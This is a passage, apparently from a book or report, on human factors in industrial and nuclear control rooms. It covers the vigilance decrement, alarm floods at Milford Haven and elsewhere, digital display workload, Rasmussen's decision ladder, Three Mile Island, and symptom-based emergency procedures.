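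Someone working the tank's valve by hand would have to keep opening it, and would probably start to wonder why. This suggests that people notice faults sooner when they control a process than when they watch a machine do it, but experiments have given conflicting results. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews the research, most of it from aircraft cockpits. In a series of experiments, Christopher Wickens and C. J. Kessel had people follow a moving target with a joystick or watch an automatic system do so. Those using the joystick detected faults faster and more accurately. But in 1977, Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry tested 15 professional pilots landing a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. The pilots were slower to detect a failure when they were controlling the affected axis by hand, and they missed failures only in that condition.

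William Rouse suggested that controlling helps if the work itself provides clues to the fault and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work. That seems a reasonable reading of the two results, since following a target is much simpler than landing an aircraft. By the same reasoning, an operator looking after one tank should notice the extra turns of the valve, but an operator looking after twenty might not.

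Gawron's review is clearer that people detect subtle faults later or not at all. In a 1968 simulator study, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it pushed the aircraft slowly off course. When an autopilot stops working, the pilot has little to notice at first, much as a leak is hard to notice while the level stays constant.

### The vigilance decrement

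How well someone notices a subtle sign also depends on how long they have been watching for it. During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols were missing signals, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to measure the problem. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes the best-known test. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small jumps, one per second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice as far, and the watcher had to press a key. The session lasted two hours.

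Watchers missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half hour, so most of the decline came early. With twelve signals per half hour, the average watcher went from missing about two to missing just over three.

Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that watchers who alternated half an hour on with half an hour off largely avoided it. Gawron lists other things that improved detection in vigilance research, though few are much use to a plant manager. They include stronger and more frequent signals, stimulants, loud noise and the threat of electric shock.

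In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that detection declines because sustained watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the watcher can restore it, not, as had seemed obvious, because the task is so easy that the mind switches off. People who had completed vigilance tasks rated their mental workload as high and reported feeling more distressed and less engaged than before they started. Blood flow to the brain also fell as detection declined. Other researchers still give boredom and wandering thoughts a larger part. But the ratings are evidence that watching is not restful, and nuclear simulator studies have also found detection to be the most demanding kind of task.

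### How far a control room resembles the laboratory

Bainbridge used the vigilance findings to argue that nobody can effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. *Case Study: Nuclear Powerplant Control Room Operators* (1991), a chapter in a report for the US Congress, applies the half-hour figure to reactor operators and describes much of their work as low-level, sustained vigilance with no physical activity. Roth and Mumaw's team looked at the same job and concluded that it was closer to problem solving than to vigilance.

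The laboratory task is very different from a normal day shift. Mackworth's watchers sat alone with one dial, knew exactly what the signal would look like, and could do nothing except press a key. Reactor operators have colleagues to talk to, logs to fill in and equipment to test. They can leave one panel to check another, or phone someone in the plant. Alarms reduce how much they have to watch. They also have expectations based on what the plant has been doing, whereas a watcher could not use the pointer's last jump to predict the next.

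The laboratory task was in some ways easier than monitoring a plant. Observers got a signal every two and a half minutes on average, and every signal was genuine. A plant operator may wait months for a serious fault, does not know what form it will take, and sees many false signs in the meantime.

A control room can be very busy when there is work to do. For *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation*, Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal (2006) recorded five crews from one plant for 40 hours during a shutdown, start-up and simulator training. At the beginning of the shutdown, the foreman was supposed to read the procedure aloud from a desk, but visited the two main operators' workstations nearly 40 times in two hours.

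The same shutdown shows how much monitoring can depend on conversation. The crew needed an auxiliary boiler, and according to the paperwork boiler 1 was available. One operator had heard from field staff that there was scaffolding next to it, doubted that it was ready, and tried to start boiler 2 instead. Boiler 2 failed to start. No instrument on the panel could show whether the scaffolding was in the way of using boiler 1, and the supervisor sent the operator to look. Half an hour later the crew learned that the scaffolding was no obstacle and the paperwork had been right.

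The comparison with vigilance tasks matters most during long stretches of steady running, which Carvalho and colleagues did not record. The Canadian studies did cover normal running, and found that operators created work for themselves by seeking out information. The vigilance decrement should therefore be smaller in a control room than on Mackworth's clock for much of the day. Monitoring is probably most like a vigilance task late at night, when the plant is at full power, no tests are scheduled and the operators have run out of things to talk about. It would also become more like one if designers automated the logs and tests that now break up the shift.

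### Underload, nights and stress

Underload occurs when a task demands far less than a person can give. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) explain in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* that it can lead to monotony and then to passive fatigue, which is tiredness from having too little to do. Overload can lead to active fatigue. An operator may go through both in one shift.

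Before choosing their questionnaires, Rey-Becerra and colleagues interviewed six control-room dispatchers at a German energy supplier. The dispatchers described quiet periods of passive monitoring when the work became monotonous and their attention slipped. A network failure would then bring several tasks and a lot of information at once, making them nervous or even angry. They found the sudden change from calm to pressure especially exhausting. This pattern is close to what one would expect of an operator supervising a reliable automatic plant, although the sample was small and the dispatchers worked with energy networks rather than power plants.

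Wang, Tao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 Chinese nuclear operators for *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*. The operators had an average of 12.4 years of experience and worked at plants with two modern reactor designs, the EPR and the AP1000. The researchers sorted the operators' remarks into seven sources of stress.

| Source of stress | Coded remarks |
|---|---|
| Complex tasks | 52 |
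| Sudden events and emergencies | 36 |
| Shifts and sustained work | 33 |
| Alarms | 29 |
| Finding and handling displays | 27 |
| Dealing with errors afterwards | 18 |
| Communication | 16 |

The operators of two highly automated designs complained mostly of having too much to do, and boredom was not among their complaints. Within the group for shifts and sustained work, 17 remarks concerned long or continuous tasks, 9 rotating shifts and 7 night work.

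That is less of a contradiction than it looks, because the interviewers were asking about psychological stress, and the experts who helped prepare the questions had advised them to focus on complex displays, complex tasks, emergencies and teamwork. An operator who found quiet nights tedious had little reason to mention it. The counts also measure how often a subject came up, not how much it affected anyone. The interviews are good evidence that supervising automation can be stressful, but they can't show that boredom is rare.

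Night work makes underload more dangerous because operators have to stay alert when they are naturally sleepy. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room staff at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. It shut the plant down a week later, the first time it had done so because of operators' conduct, and the plant stayed shut for two years. NRC investigators found that for at least five months, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., one or more of the control-room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties.

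Peach Bottom shows that a crew can stop monitoring for long periods without any sign of it in the plant's behavior, because the automation keeps the plant running. No accident resulted. The 1991 case study attributes the crew's conduct to poor management as well as fatigue and disrupted body clocks, so the effect of monitoring itself is hard to separate from these other causes.

*Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems*, a small study of another monitoring job, also found greater fatigue on night shifts. It covered 32 shifts worked by 23 people who supervise ship traffic. On a standard sleepiness scale, their average rating rose from 1.67 to 4.00 over a night shift, but only from 1.75 to 2.13 over a morning shift. However, only six of the shifts were at night, and they lasted ten hours instead of seven, so the longer hours may explain some of the extra fatigue. Ratings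 of mental workload rose on every shift, with no reliable difference between night and day. A supervisor can apparently become much sleepier without finding the work much more demanding, so a workload questionnaire alone would miss the sleepiness.

The 1991 case study recommends changing an operator's tasks about every two hours, and not leaving anyone to monitor the control board at night for longer than that without relief. It also suggests scheduling physical work for the night shift, letting operators take breaks away from the panel, and encouraging them to walk around and talk to colleagues. Difficult mental work should wait until people are more alert. Managers can postpone planned work, but operators have to diagnose a fault when it occurs, even at four in the morning.

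## Reading screens and handling alarms

To diagnose a fault, an operator first has to find the right readings. In older control rooms they are on the panels, and an operator who has worked there for years knows where to look. Operators in newer control rooms have to call them up on a computer.

### From a wall of instruments to a few screens

Operators in conventional nuclear control rooms "walk the boards", moving along the panels on foot. Every dial, switch and alarm light has a fixed place, which engineers call spatial dedication. An operator can glance along a row of four level indicators and notice that one is out of line without reading the numbers. With practice, this takes very little attention.

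A computer-based control room puts the same information, and usually much more, on a few screens. The system may have thousands of display pages, but an operator can see only a handful at a time. In 1990, David Woods and colleagues called this limited view the keyhole effect, because it is like looking into a room through a keyhole. The operator now opens one page after another, has to remember what was on the last one, and can mistake one page for a similar one.

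All this adds work. The NRC's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety* (2002) defines interface management as what operators do to handle the displays and controls rather than the plant. It includes finding a page, arranging windows, choosing which trends to plot, and setting up shortcuts.

The change to computer screens also helped operators, because a computer can combine readings. A conventional panel mostly has one indicator for each sensor, as O'Hara, Higgins and Kramer point out. In the example of the leaking tank, a panel operator would have to read two flow meters, subtract one from the other and remember the answer from an hour ago. A screen can plot the difference as a single line, which would start to climb as soon as the leak began. A computer can also work out how far the reactor's water is from boiling, which depends on both pressure and temperature.

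But the designer has to think of the useful comparison in advance. Designers usually organize pages by plant system, but the NRC researchers found that routine tasks tend to cut across systems. An operator may therefore have to flip repeatedly between the same few pages, which is known as display thrashing.

The researchers looked for two ways that interface management could harm an operator's main work: searching for a page could take attention away from the plant, or an operator too busy with the plant to search could decide without available information. They found signs of both in published research, interviews, visits to seven process control facilities and two simulator studies, though few earlier studies had examined the question directly. Operators often stayed with whatever pages were already open, even when they weren't busy. Some did not know where the information was, and others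 did not think finding it was worth the effort.

Many operators dealt with the problem by giving each screen a permanent function, which recreated a small fixed panel. Designers had expected them to rearrange the screens for each situation. In control rooms that had both kinds of equipment, operators often went back to the fixed instruments in difficult situations.

It is less certain whether any of this endangers a plant. A team of specialists reviewed a hypothetical control-room upgrade and judged it likely to be "potentially safety significant". However, a "likely" answer to any one of seven questions was enough for that rating, and the team relied on its own judgment rather than on accident counts.

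### Five actions to adjust one valve

A step from an emergency procedure shows how the extra work arises. Pang and Dai (2025), in *Research on Task Complexity Measurements in Human—Computer Interaction in Nuclear Power Plant*, studied a procedure for a small leak in a reactor's cooling circuit. In step 25, the operator restores charging, the normal supply of water to the circuit. Finally, the operator adjusts the charging flow to maintain the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls the circuit's pressure.

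| Action | Result | Does the display change? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the reactor coolant system page | The valve's symbol appears | Yes |
| Click the symbol | A control window opens on top of the page | Yes |
| Double-click the input box | The box accepts typing | No |
| Type a value | The new setting appears in the box | No |
| Click to confirm | The command goes to the valve | No |

The operator makes two display changes and five actions, and only the last action affects the plant. Closing the window adds a third display change. On a conventional panel, the operator could turn one control while watching the level gauge. Holding a level usually takes several corrections, and an operator who opens and closes the window for each one would need nine display changes to make four. Leaving the window open avoids most of these changes but covers part of the page.

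Pang and Dai carried out all of step 25 on a simulator and counted 45 actions. To turn such counts into a score, they borrowed a formula that the computer scientist Maurice Halstead devised to estimate the effort of writing a program:

E = η₁ × N₂ × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂) ÷ (2 × η₂)

Here η₁ is the number of different kinds of action, such as clicking or typing, and η₂ is the number of different kinds of item the operator acts on, such as valves or input boxes. N₁ is the total number of actions, and N₂ is the total number of times the operator uses an item. For step 25 these are 5, 10, 45 and 44, so

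E = 5 × 44 × 89 × log₂15 ÷ 20 ≈ 3,825.

For comparison, a simple task in which the operator adjusts a valve and starts a pump scores about 145.

This formula covers only the handling of the screen. Pang and Dai added three scores for the procedure itself: how much information the step requires, how irregular its logic is, and how large it is. Each uses entropy, a measure of variety from information theory. They draw the step as a diagram, sort the points in it into classes, and calculate

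H = −Σ p × log₂p,

where p is the share of points in each class. For the size of step 25, the diagram had 11 points, each in a class of its own, which gives log₂11, or about 3.46. They then put the four scores on a common scale and combined them with nearly equal weights:

complexity = √[(0.259 × information)² + (0.233 × logic)² + (0.255 × size)² + (0.253 × screen handling)²]

Step 25 came out at 1.83, the second highest of the 30 steps they scored.

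To test the measure, six graduate students worked through the steps one at a time on a simulator and rated their mental workload on a questionnaire. Differences in complexity accounted for 68 percent of the variation in average workload ratings between steps and 79 percent of the variation in average time. Step 25 took 136 seconds on average, and the students rated its workload at 77 out of 100. The least complex step took nine seconds and scored 41.

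These relationships are strong, but that is unsurprising, since steps with more to do usually take longer. The reported regressions use only the combined score, so they do not show how much screen handling contributed. The fitted line also predicts an impossible time of about minus 3.5 seconds for the least complex step. Experienced operators working as a crew might find different steps hard. The measure would probably be most useful for comparing two screen designs for the same step, which the experiment did not try.

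### A fully digital plant in service

Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor that began supplying electricity in 2023, has a fully digital control room. For *Initial Operating Experiences in a Digital Control Room*, Koskinen, Laarni and colleagues (2024) sent a 60-question survey to all 30 of the reactor's operators in December 2023, and 26 replied. The researchers wrote the questions after walking through the plant's training simulator with two instructors.

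The operators were generally satisfied. They said the control room helped them keep track of the plant, and they did not regard the keyhole effect or the work of handling displays as a major problem. They actively used three large shared screens. After early experience, the plant had added screens to the operators' desks, and operators had thought carefully about which pages to keep in view.

Some operators, however, wanted better alarm prioritization and easier ways to retrieve data, and there were complaints about the placing of phones and a camera system that did not work properly. Operators could choose between paper and on-screen procedures, and preferred paper because they had trained with it and found it easier to annotate and leaf through. The on-screen version sometimes failed to open or scroll, and some operators did not want to give up a screen of plant information to make room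 for a procedure. This reluctance suggests that screen space was still scarce, and that the operators had coped with the keyhole effect by reserving screens for particular pages, much as the NRC's researchers had seen elsewhere.

Another worry about digital control rooms is that operators lose track of what their colleagues are doing. On a conventional panel, everyone in the room can see when a turbine operator is working at the feedwater controls, but an operator sitting at a desk could be working on almost anything. American operators and specialists raised such concerns in *Defining mutual awareness* (2019). An NRC simulator study of computerized displays, alarms and procedures found that these systems supported crews well but changed how the crews were organized and communicated.

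The Finnish operators mostly said they could follow one another's work through the displays. The survey did not establish how, and Koskinen and colleagues recommend interviews and simulator experiments to find out. It also covered mainly normal running and took place less than a year after the plant entered service. Operators can report that a page is annoying to find, but they may not know what information they missed because they never looked for it.

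### How one fault sets off many alarms

Alarms alert operators to some problems they would otherwise have to find themselves. When a measurement crosses a limit, the control system plays a sound, flashes a light or symbol, and usually adds a message to a list. The operator silences the sound and acknowledges the alarm, ideally after understanding it. Under the definition used by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act, but many alarms in real plants don't meet this definition.

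When a feedwater pump stops, an alarm sounds, soon followed by others for low pressure at the pump's outlet, low feedwater flow, and a mismatch between feedwater and steam flow. Alarms for low water level in each steam generator come next. If the reactor then shuts down automatically, steam flow and power fall below limits that engineers chose for normal running, which sets off still more alarms even though low power is expected after a shutdown. A measurement hovering around its limit can also set off the same alarm repeatedly, which engineers call chattering.

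Nearly all of these alarms are accurate, but each has its own limit, and a basic alarm system does not separate the alarm that points to the cause from those that are consequences. An alarm flood is a burst of alarms faster than an operator can read and act on. Floods happened before control rooms had screens. At Three Mile Island, for example, operators faced more than a hundred alarms within minutes on a conventional panel. Computers made floods easier to create because adding an alarm no longer meant finding space for another light and wiring it up.

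### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators kept one of them running, a cracking unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Liquid was flowing into one of its vessels while the outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed the valve as open.

The liquid had no other way out, so it flowed through the pressure-relief system towards the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas. It overfilled a drum there and entered a corroded pipe that was not built to carry liquid. The pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the first disturbance. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

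In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Reading each message and deciding whether it mattered would have taken all their time, leaving none to work out where the liquid was going. They also had to trace the liquid using display pages that each covered only part of the process. A page comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out of it could have shown them that the valve reading was false.

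The investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, found that the graphics lacked the necessary overviews of the process and that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Overview displays have since become a standard remedy. The report also criticizes inadequate maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. If the same operators had received only 20 alarms, they would have had time to read them, but with so many causes it is hard to know whether they would have prevented the explosion.

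### How many alarms an operator can handle

Industry now has fairly specific benchmarks. A widely used guide, EEMUA 191, first appeared in 1999 from a British association of equipment users. The fourth edition came out in late 2024 and added material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). Emerson, which makes control systems, publishes a set of typical targets, including these:

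| Measure, for one operator | Target | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | More than 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Chattering and fleeting alarms | 0 | More than 5 |
| Alarms active for over 24 hours | Fewer than 5 on any day | More than 5 |

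IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, and considers the flood over when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had divided the alarms equally, each would have received about 125 in ten minutes.

Averages can hide such an event. An operator who received 280 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day would still meet the target average of two per ten minutes. If that was the only flood in a month, the plant would have spent well under 1 percent of its time in flood. The flood would exceed the limit on the busiest ten minutes, but a count of violations treats a burst of 11 alarms the same as one of 250.

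The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) saw this gap after a fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, more than 3,700 alarms went off in the 12 hours before the fire and distracted the control-room operators, who responded late or incorrectly to critical ones. The alarms averaged 51 every ten minutes, so even if four operators had shared them equally, each would still have averaged more than the flood threshold over those 12 hours.

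The CSB asked the International Society of Automation, which publishes the main American alarm standard, to add targets for the duration, number of alarms and peak alarm rate of individual floods. The society had agreed and supplied a timetable by May 2025, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). The CSB also reports that the refinery's new owner now reviews every time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

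The benchmarks give little indication of how much better operators perform when a plant meets them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested a related remedy, ranking alarms so that the important ones stand out. They had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had unranked alarms, a second had ranked alarms, a third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had ranked alarms, procedures and an AI adviser. Everyone faced three faults, and only the third, in which the reactor could overheat, caused an alarm flood.

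Prioritization made no reliable difference to error rates in the first two scenarios. In the flood scenario, the group that had it made fewer errors, meaning that fewer of them let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. They also acknowledged and silenced more alarms, but they set the cooling less accurately, measured against the middle of the range given in the procedure. Amazu and colleagues describe this group's response times as longer, which was probably a good sign, because "response time" here meant how long a participant kept working before the temperature shot up.

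The result fits the idea that ranking alarms matters most when there are too many to read, but the evidence is not strong. The comparison between the two groups involved 31 statistical tests, so one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. Seven looked significant, and the difference in errors was among the weaker of these. Moving procedures from paper to the screen did not reliably reduce errors further.

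### When most alarms are false

An operator can also have trouble with alarms that arrive one at a time if most of them are false. Even an apparently excellent alarm can be false most of the times it sounds.

Suppose a system checks a pump regularly, and a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The alarm catches 99 percent of faults and sounds falsely in only 1 percent of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 faults, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound for 1 percent of the 99,900 healthy checks, which is 999 times. Of 1,098 alarms, only 99 are real:

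99 ÷ (99 + 999) ≈ 9 percent.

The false alarms outnumber the real ones because far more checks are made when nothing is wrong than during a fault. Catching the last 1 percent of faults would therefore hardly help, but reducing false alarms would help a great deal, as would requiring two independent sensors to agree before the alarm sounds.

| Arrangement, per 100,000 checks | Faults caught out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
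|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches every fault | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| One-tenth as many false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |

The last row shows why operators are wise to check a second instrument before acting. Operators who do this miss one more fault in every hundred. The calculation holds only if the two sensors go wrong for different reasons. If the same maintenance job disturbs both, the second reading adds little evidence.

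An operator who has met the original alarm many times will have learned that it is usually wrong. In laboratory experiments in the 1990s, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to an alarm about as often as it was true. If operators did the same here, they would ignore about nine alarms in ten, including most of those caused by real faults. Trained crews have procedures and colleagues to prevent this. They are more likely to respond slowly, or to silence the sound and look for confirmation when they have time.

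This caution can be reasonable on a quiet day but wrong an hour later. Suppose a storm or a failed power supply raises the chance of a pump fault from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The same alarm, with the same sensor and limit, is now right about 92 percent of the time. An operator who has learned over months to doubt it must start believing it, perhaps while dozens of other alarms are sounding.

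## Diagnosing faults and choosing a response

An operator who concludes that an alarm is real still has to find out what is wrong and decide what to do about it. This can take a second when the operator has seen the same fault many times, but sometimes nobody in the control room has seen anything like it. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, recorded operators at work and studied accident reports to understand how people think in each case.

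### Skill, rules and knowledge

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen divided behaviour at work into three levels. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs no conscious attention once a person has decided to act. An operator who has spent years holding a water level by hand makes small corrections without thinking about each one, and might struggle to explain them. Rule-based behaviour is recognizing a familiar situation and applying a known rule, such as starting the standby pump when the running one trips. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure.

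Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The operator has to set a goal and test possible plans against a mental model of the plant before trying one. The name is a little misleading, since rules contain knowledge too; the difference is that the operator is now reasoning about causes and effects. A trainee may have to reason through a change of feedwater valves that an experienced colleague does by rule.

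Operators can use the same reading at all three levels. A rising water level can guide the hand on a valve, trigger a rule to reduce the flow when the level is high, or help the operator reason about where the water is coming from and going. Rasmussen called these uses signals, signs and symbols, and noted that people find it hard to switch between them. An operator who treats a high level only as a sign will reduce the flow even when the level is high for a reason the rule does not cover.

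### The decision ladder and a leaking tube

*The human data processor as a system component* (Rasmussen, 1974) set out the steps between noticing a change and acting on it, all of which a novice has to take. The scheme drew on accident records and on what operators said aloud while starting up a power plant. It became known as the decision ladder because the operator climbs from separate readings to a view of the whole plant and its goals, then comes back down to particular valves and switches.

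Suppose a tube in steam generator B starts to leak badly. The reactor water inside the tube carries some radioactivity and is at more than twice the pressure of the water outside, so it flows out through the hole.

| Rung | What the operator does | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Responds to a radiation alarm on a steam line | The alarm, and whether anyone is testing the monitor |
| Observe | Checks the pressurizer and compares the steam generators | Pressures, levels, flows and radiation readings |
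| Identify | Concludes that a tube in generator B is leaking | Readings that distinguish this from a broken pipe or a bad monitor |
| Interpret and choose a goal | Judges that the reactor is losing water and radioactive steam could escape, so safety comes before output | The size of the leak, and the routes by which steam could get out |
| Choose the task | Decides to isolate B, cool the reactor through the other generators and lower its pressure | Which equipment is working, and how the reactor will respond |
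| Plan | Puts the steps in order | The written procedure, or knowledge of the plant |
| Act | Operates the valves and pumps, and checks the result | Valve positions, pressures and trends |

The leak stops when the pressures on the two sides of the hole are equal. The operator has to cool the reactor's water before lowering its pressure that far, because hot water boils when the pressure drops. Someone who understood this could work out the order of the steps without a procedure, though probably not quickly.

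Identifying the fault is often the hardest part. A leaking steam generator tube and a broken pipe inside the containment, the building around the reactor, both make the pressurizer's pressure and level fall. Radioactivity in the steam or a containment that stays dry points to the leaking tube.

Experienced operators rarely go through every step of the decision ladder. One who recognizes the pattern of a leaking tube may go straight from the readings to isolating generator B. Rasmussen found that highly trained operators hardly read their instruments. They guessed the plant's state and looked at the panel to confirm or reject the guess. In the extreme case, operators expect a particular task so strongly that they start it when an alarm sounds, without checking further.

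Operators can also act before they know the cause. If the reactor is losing water, they can add more before finding out where it is going. Rasmussen thought that in an emergency operators should restore the upset balance first, then look for the broken component when the plant is stable.

These shortcuts save time, but Rasmussen and Lind (1982), in *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, warn that they can mislead operators in less familiar situations. The readings an operator uses to recognize a fault may be typical of that fault but also occur with others. For example, falling pressure in the pressurizer is typical of a leaking tube, but a broken pipe can also cause it, so an operator who checked nothing else could not tell which had occurred.

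### Why the hard cases are left

Skill-based and rule-based work is the easiest to automate, because the designer can specify it in advance. In Rasmussen's terms, holding a water level steady is skill-based, and tripping the reactor when the level falls too low is rule-based. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) classifies most existing automation as skill-based or rule-based and leaves knowledge-based work to people.

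Their example of a rule going wrong is the original MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which pushed the nose down when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the airflow. In two fatal crashes, the sensor was wrong. A person who knew the software was meant to prevent stalls and had seen the aircraft climb and accelerate normally would have suspected the sensor.

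Van Paassen and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that artificial intelligence lacks this kind of awareness, and AI systems have since become much better at reasoning. But a conventional controller or trip circuit does not check whether its action still serves its purpose.

The leftover problem also arises when people must handle the cases that designers cannot specify. Rasmussen and Lind considered this arrangement inadequate even when designers wrote detailed instructions for abnormal situations, because the instructions covered only situations the designers had thought of.

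The pattern has a reason besides convenience. In a well-designed plant, dangerous events should be rare, and the most dangerous will often combine several faults. Designers have trouble foreseeing such combinations, and operators have had little chance to practise handling them. Mistakes in frequent tasks are usually low-risk and easy to correct, so operators learn these tasks well and designers know how to automate them. Automation therefore takes over much of the work that operators would have done best.

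### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the main feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor's pressure rose, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape.

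When the relief valve's light on the panel went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only that the control system had stopped sending the electrical signal to open the valve. It did not indicate the valve's actual position.

After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and forced more water into the reactor. The reactor had too little water, but the operators concluded that it had too much because the level in the pressurizer was rising. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the cooling circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. Swell had misled naval watchkeepers in much the same way.

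Within about five minutes of the first fault, the operators had stopped one emergency pump and cut back the flow from another. They feared "going solid", which means filling the pressurizer completely and losing the steam cushion that absorbs pressure changes. An NRC analysis attributes this fear largely to their earlier navy training, in which going solid had come to seem about the worst condition a plant could be in. They had also learned to recognize a small leak by a falling pressurizer level, but this time the level was high.

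Other readings suggested that the valve was open, including a hot discharge pipe and rising pressure in the tank that collected the escaping water. The operators already knew that a valve was leaking slightly, which seemed to explain the hot pipe. They could not see the tank's gauges from where they normally worked. The flood of alarms distracted them, and the printer that logged the alarms fell far behind. When temperature sensors above the core later gave very high readings, people in the control room thought the sensors were faulty.

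A supervisor arriving for the next shift looked at the readings afresh and suspected the relief valve. At 6:22 a.m., two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, the crew closed a block valve in the same line and stopped the leak. Even then, nobody understood how much water the reactor had lost, and about half the core eventually melted.

The operators went wrong on the "identify" rung. They cut back the emergency water, which would have made sense for a reactor with too much water. One of them, Edward Frederick, told Congress that the emergency procedure had shaped how they interpreted the high level, and that the procedure covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Another, Craig Faust, recalled that the crew were "still trying to determine which procedure to go by". There was no procedure for what was happening. Rasmussen used their testimony to show how hard it is to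 stop looking for a rule and start reasoning about the plant.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively minor if the emergency pumps had kept running. It also blamed the training, the procedures, the control room and the organizations responsible for them. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve had also stuck open, and the operators had cut back emergency water as the water level in the pressurizer rose. That reactor was at low power, and the operators found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Two crews at different plants made the same mistake, so poor individual judgment does not fully explain it.

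### Procedures that do not start with a diagnosis

Seventeen days after the accident, in *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), the NRC ordered plant owners to write procedures for recognizing an open relief valve and closing the block valve. It suggested clues such as the temperature of the discharge pipe. The procedures gave operators a rule for that fault but would not help them with one that nobody had anticipated.

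Emergency procedures were event-based, so operators had to identify the fault, such as a broken pipe or a leaking tube, before they could pick the right instructions. If they misidentified it, they could carry out every step correctly and still be following the wrong procedure. Two simultaneous faults might not match any available procedure.

Plants therefore changed to symptom-based procedures, which direct operators by what the instruments show. The NRC's *Task HF4* described the aim as controlling an upset without first diagnosing the event that started it. The NRC's later guidance for reviewing new plants includes the same requirement. The IAEA adds that operators should not have to rely on memorized responses in complicated events. In Europe, EDF and AREVA's *PCSR*, a safety report for the EPR, describes a related "state oriented approach".

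In the Westinghouse version, the crew begins with the same procedure after any reactor trip. They confirm that automatic systems have worked, then go through a series of checks that lead to more specific procedures. One of these is still for a ruptured tube, but operators reach it by following readings, so they do not have to guess the fault at the start. Separately, they keep checking a short list of safety functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and supplying enough water to the core. If one of these is in serious danger, restoring it takes priority over the procedure they were following.

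Operators can choose a response without diagnosing the fault, for example by checking how close the water is to boiling. At a normal reactor pressure of about 155 bar, water boils at roughly 345 °C, so water at 300 °C has a margin of about 45 degrees. If the pressure falls to about 86 bar, that margin falls to zero. A rule against cutting emergency water without an adequate margin would have required the crew at Three Mile Island to keep the pumps running, whatever the level in the pressurizer and whether or not anyone suspected the valve.

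These procedures relieve operators of much of the early diagnosis, when time is shortest. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) quotes the group that maintains the Westinghouse procedures as saying that "the operator responds to the changing states rather than controlling the plant". But Massaiu points out elsewhere that operators still have to judge whether the conditions for entering a procedure are met, track their path through it, and assess whether that path is right. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* also raises the concern that quite different accidents can share symptoms.

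This became a practical problem at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona on 14 March 1993, when a steam generator tube ruptured. The procedure used radiation alarms to identify this fault. The crew twice reached the relevant step when the monitors were not in alarm, so the procedure led them away from the correct diagnosis. Their training emphasized strict compliance, which reinforced their decision not to go back and repeat the step.

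The crew nevertheless realized that a tube had ruptured. They switched to a procedure for restoring safety functions, which let them treat the loss of water and gave them another chance to diagnose the fault. By then the radiation alarms had returned, and the crew brought the plant to a safe state. They had followed a procedure throughout, but only their own understanding of the plant could have led them to choose the one for restoring safety functions.

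### Holding on to the first explanation

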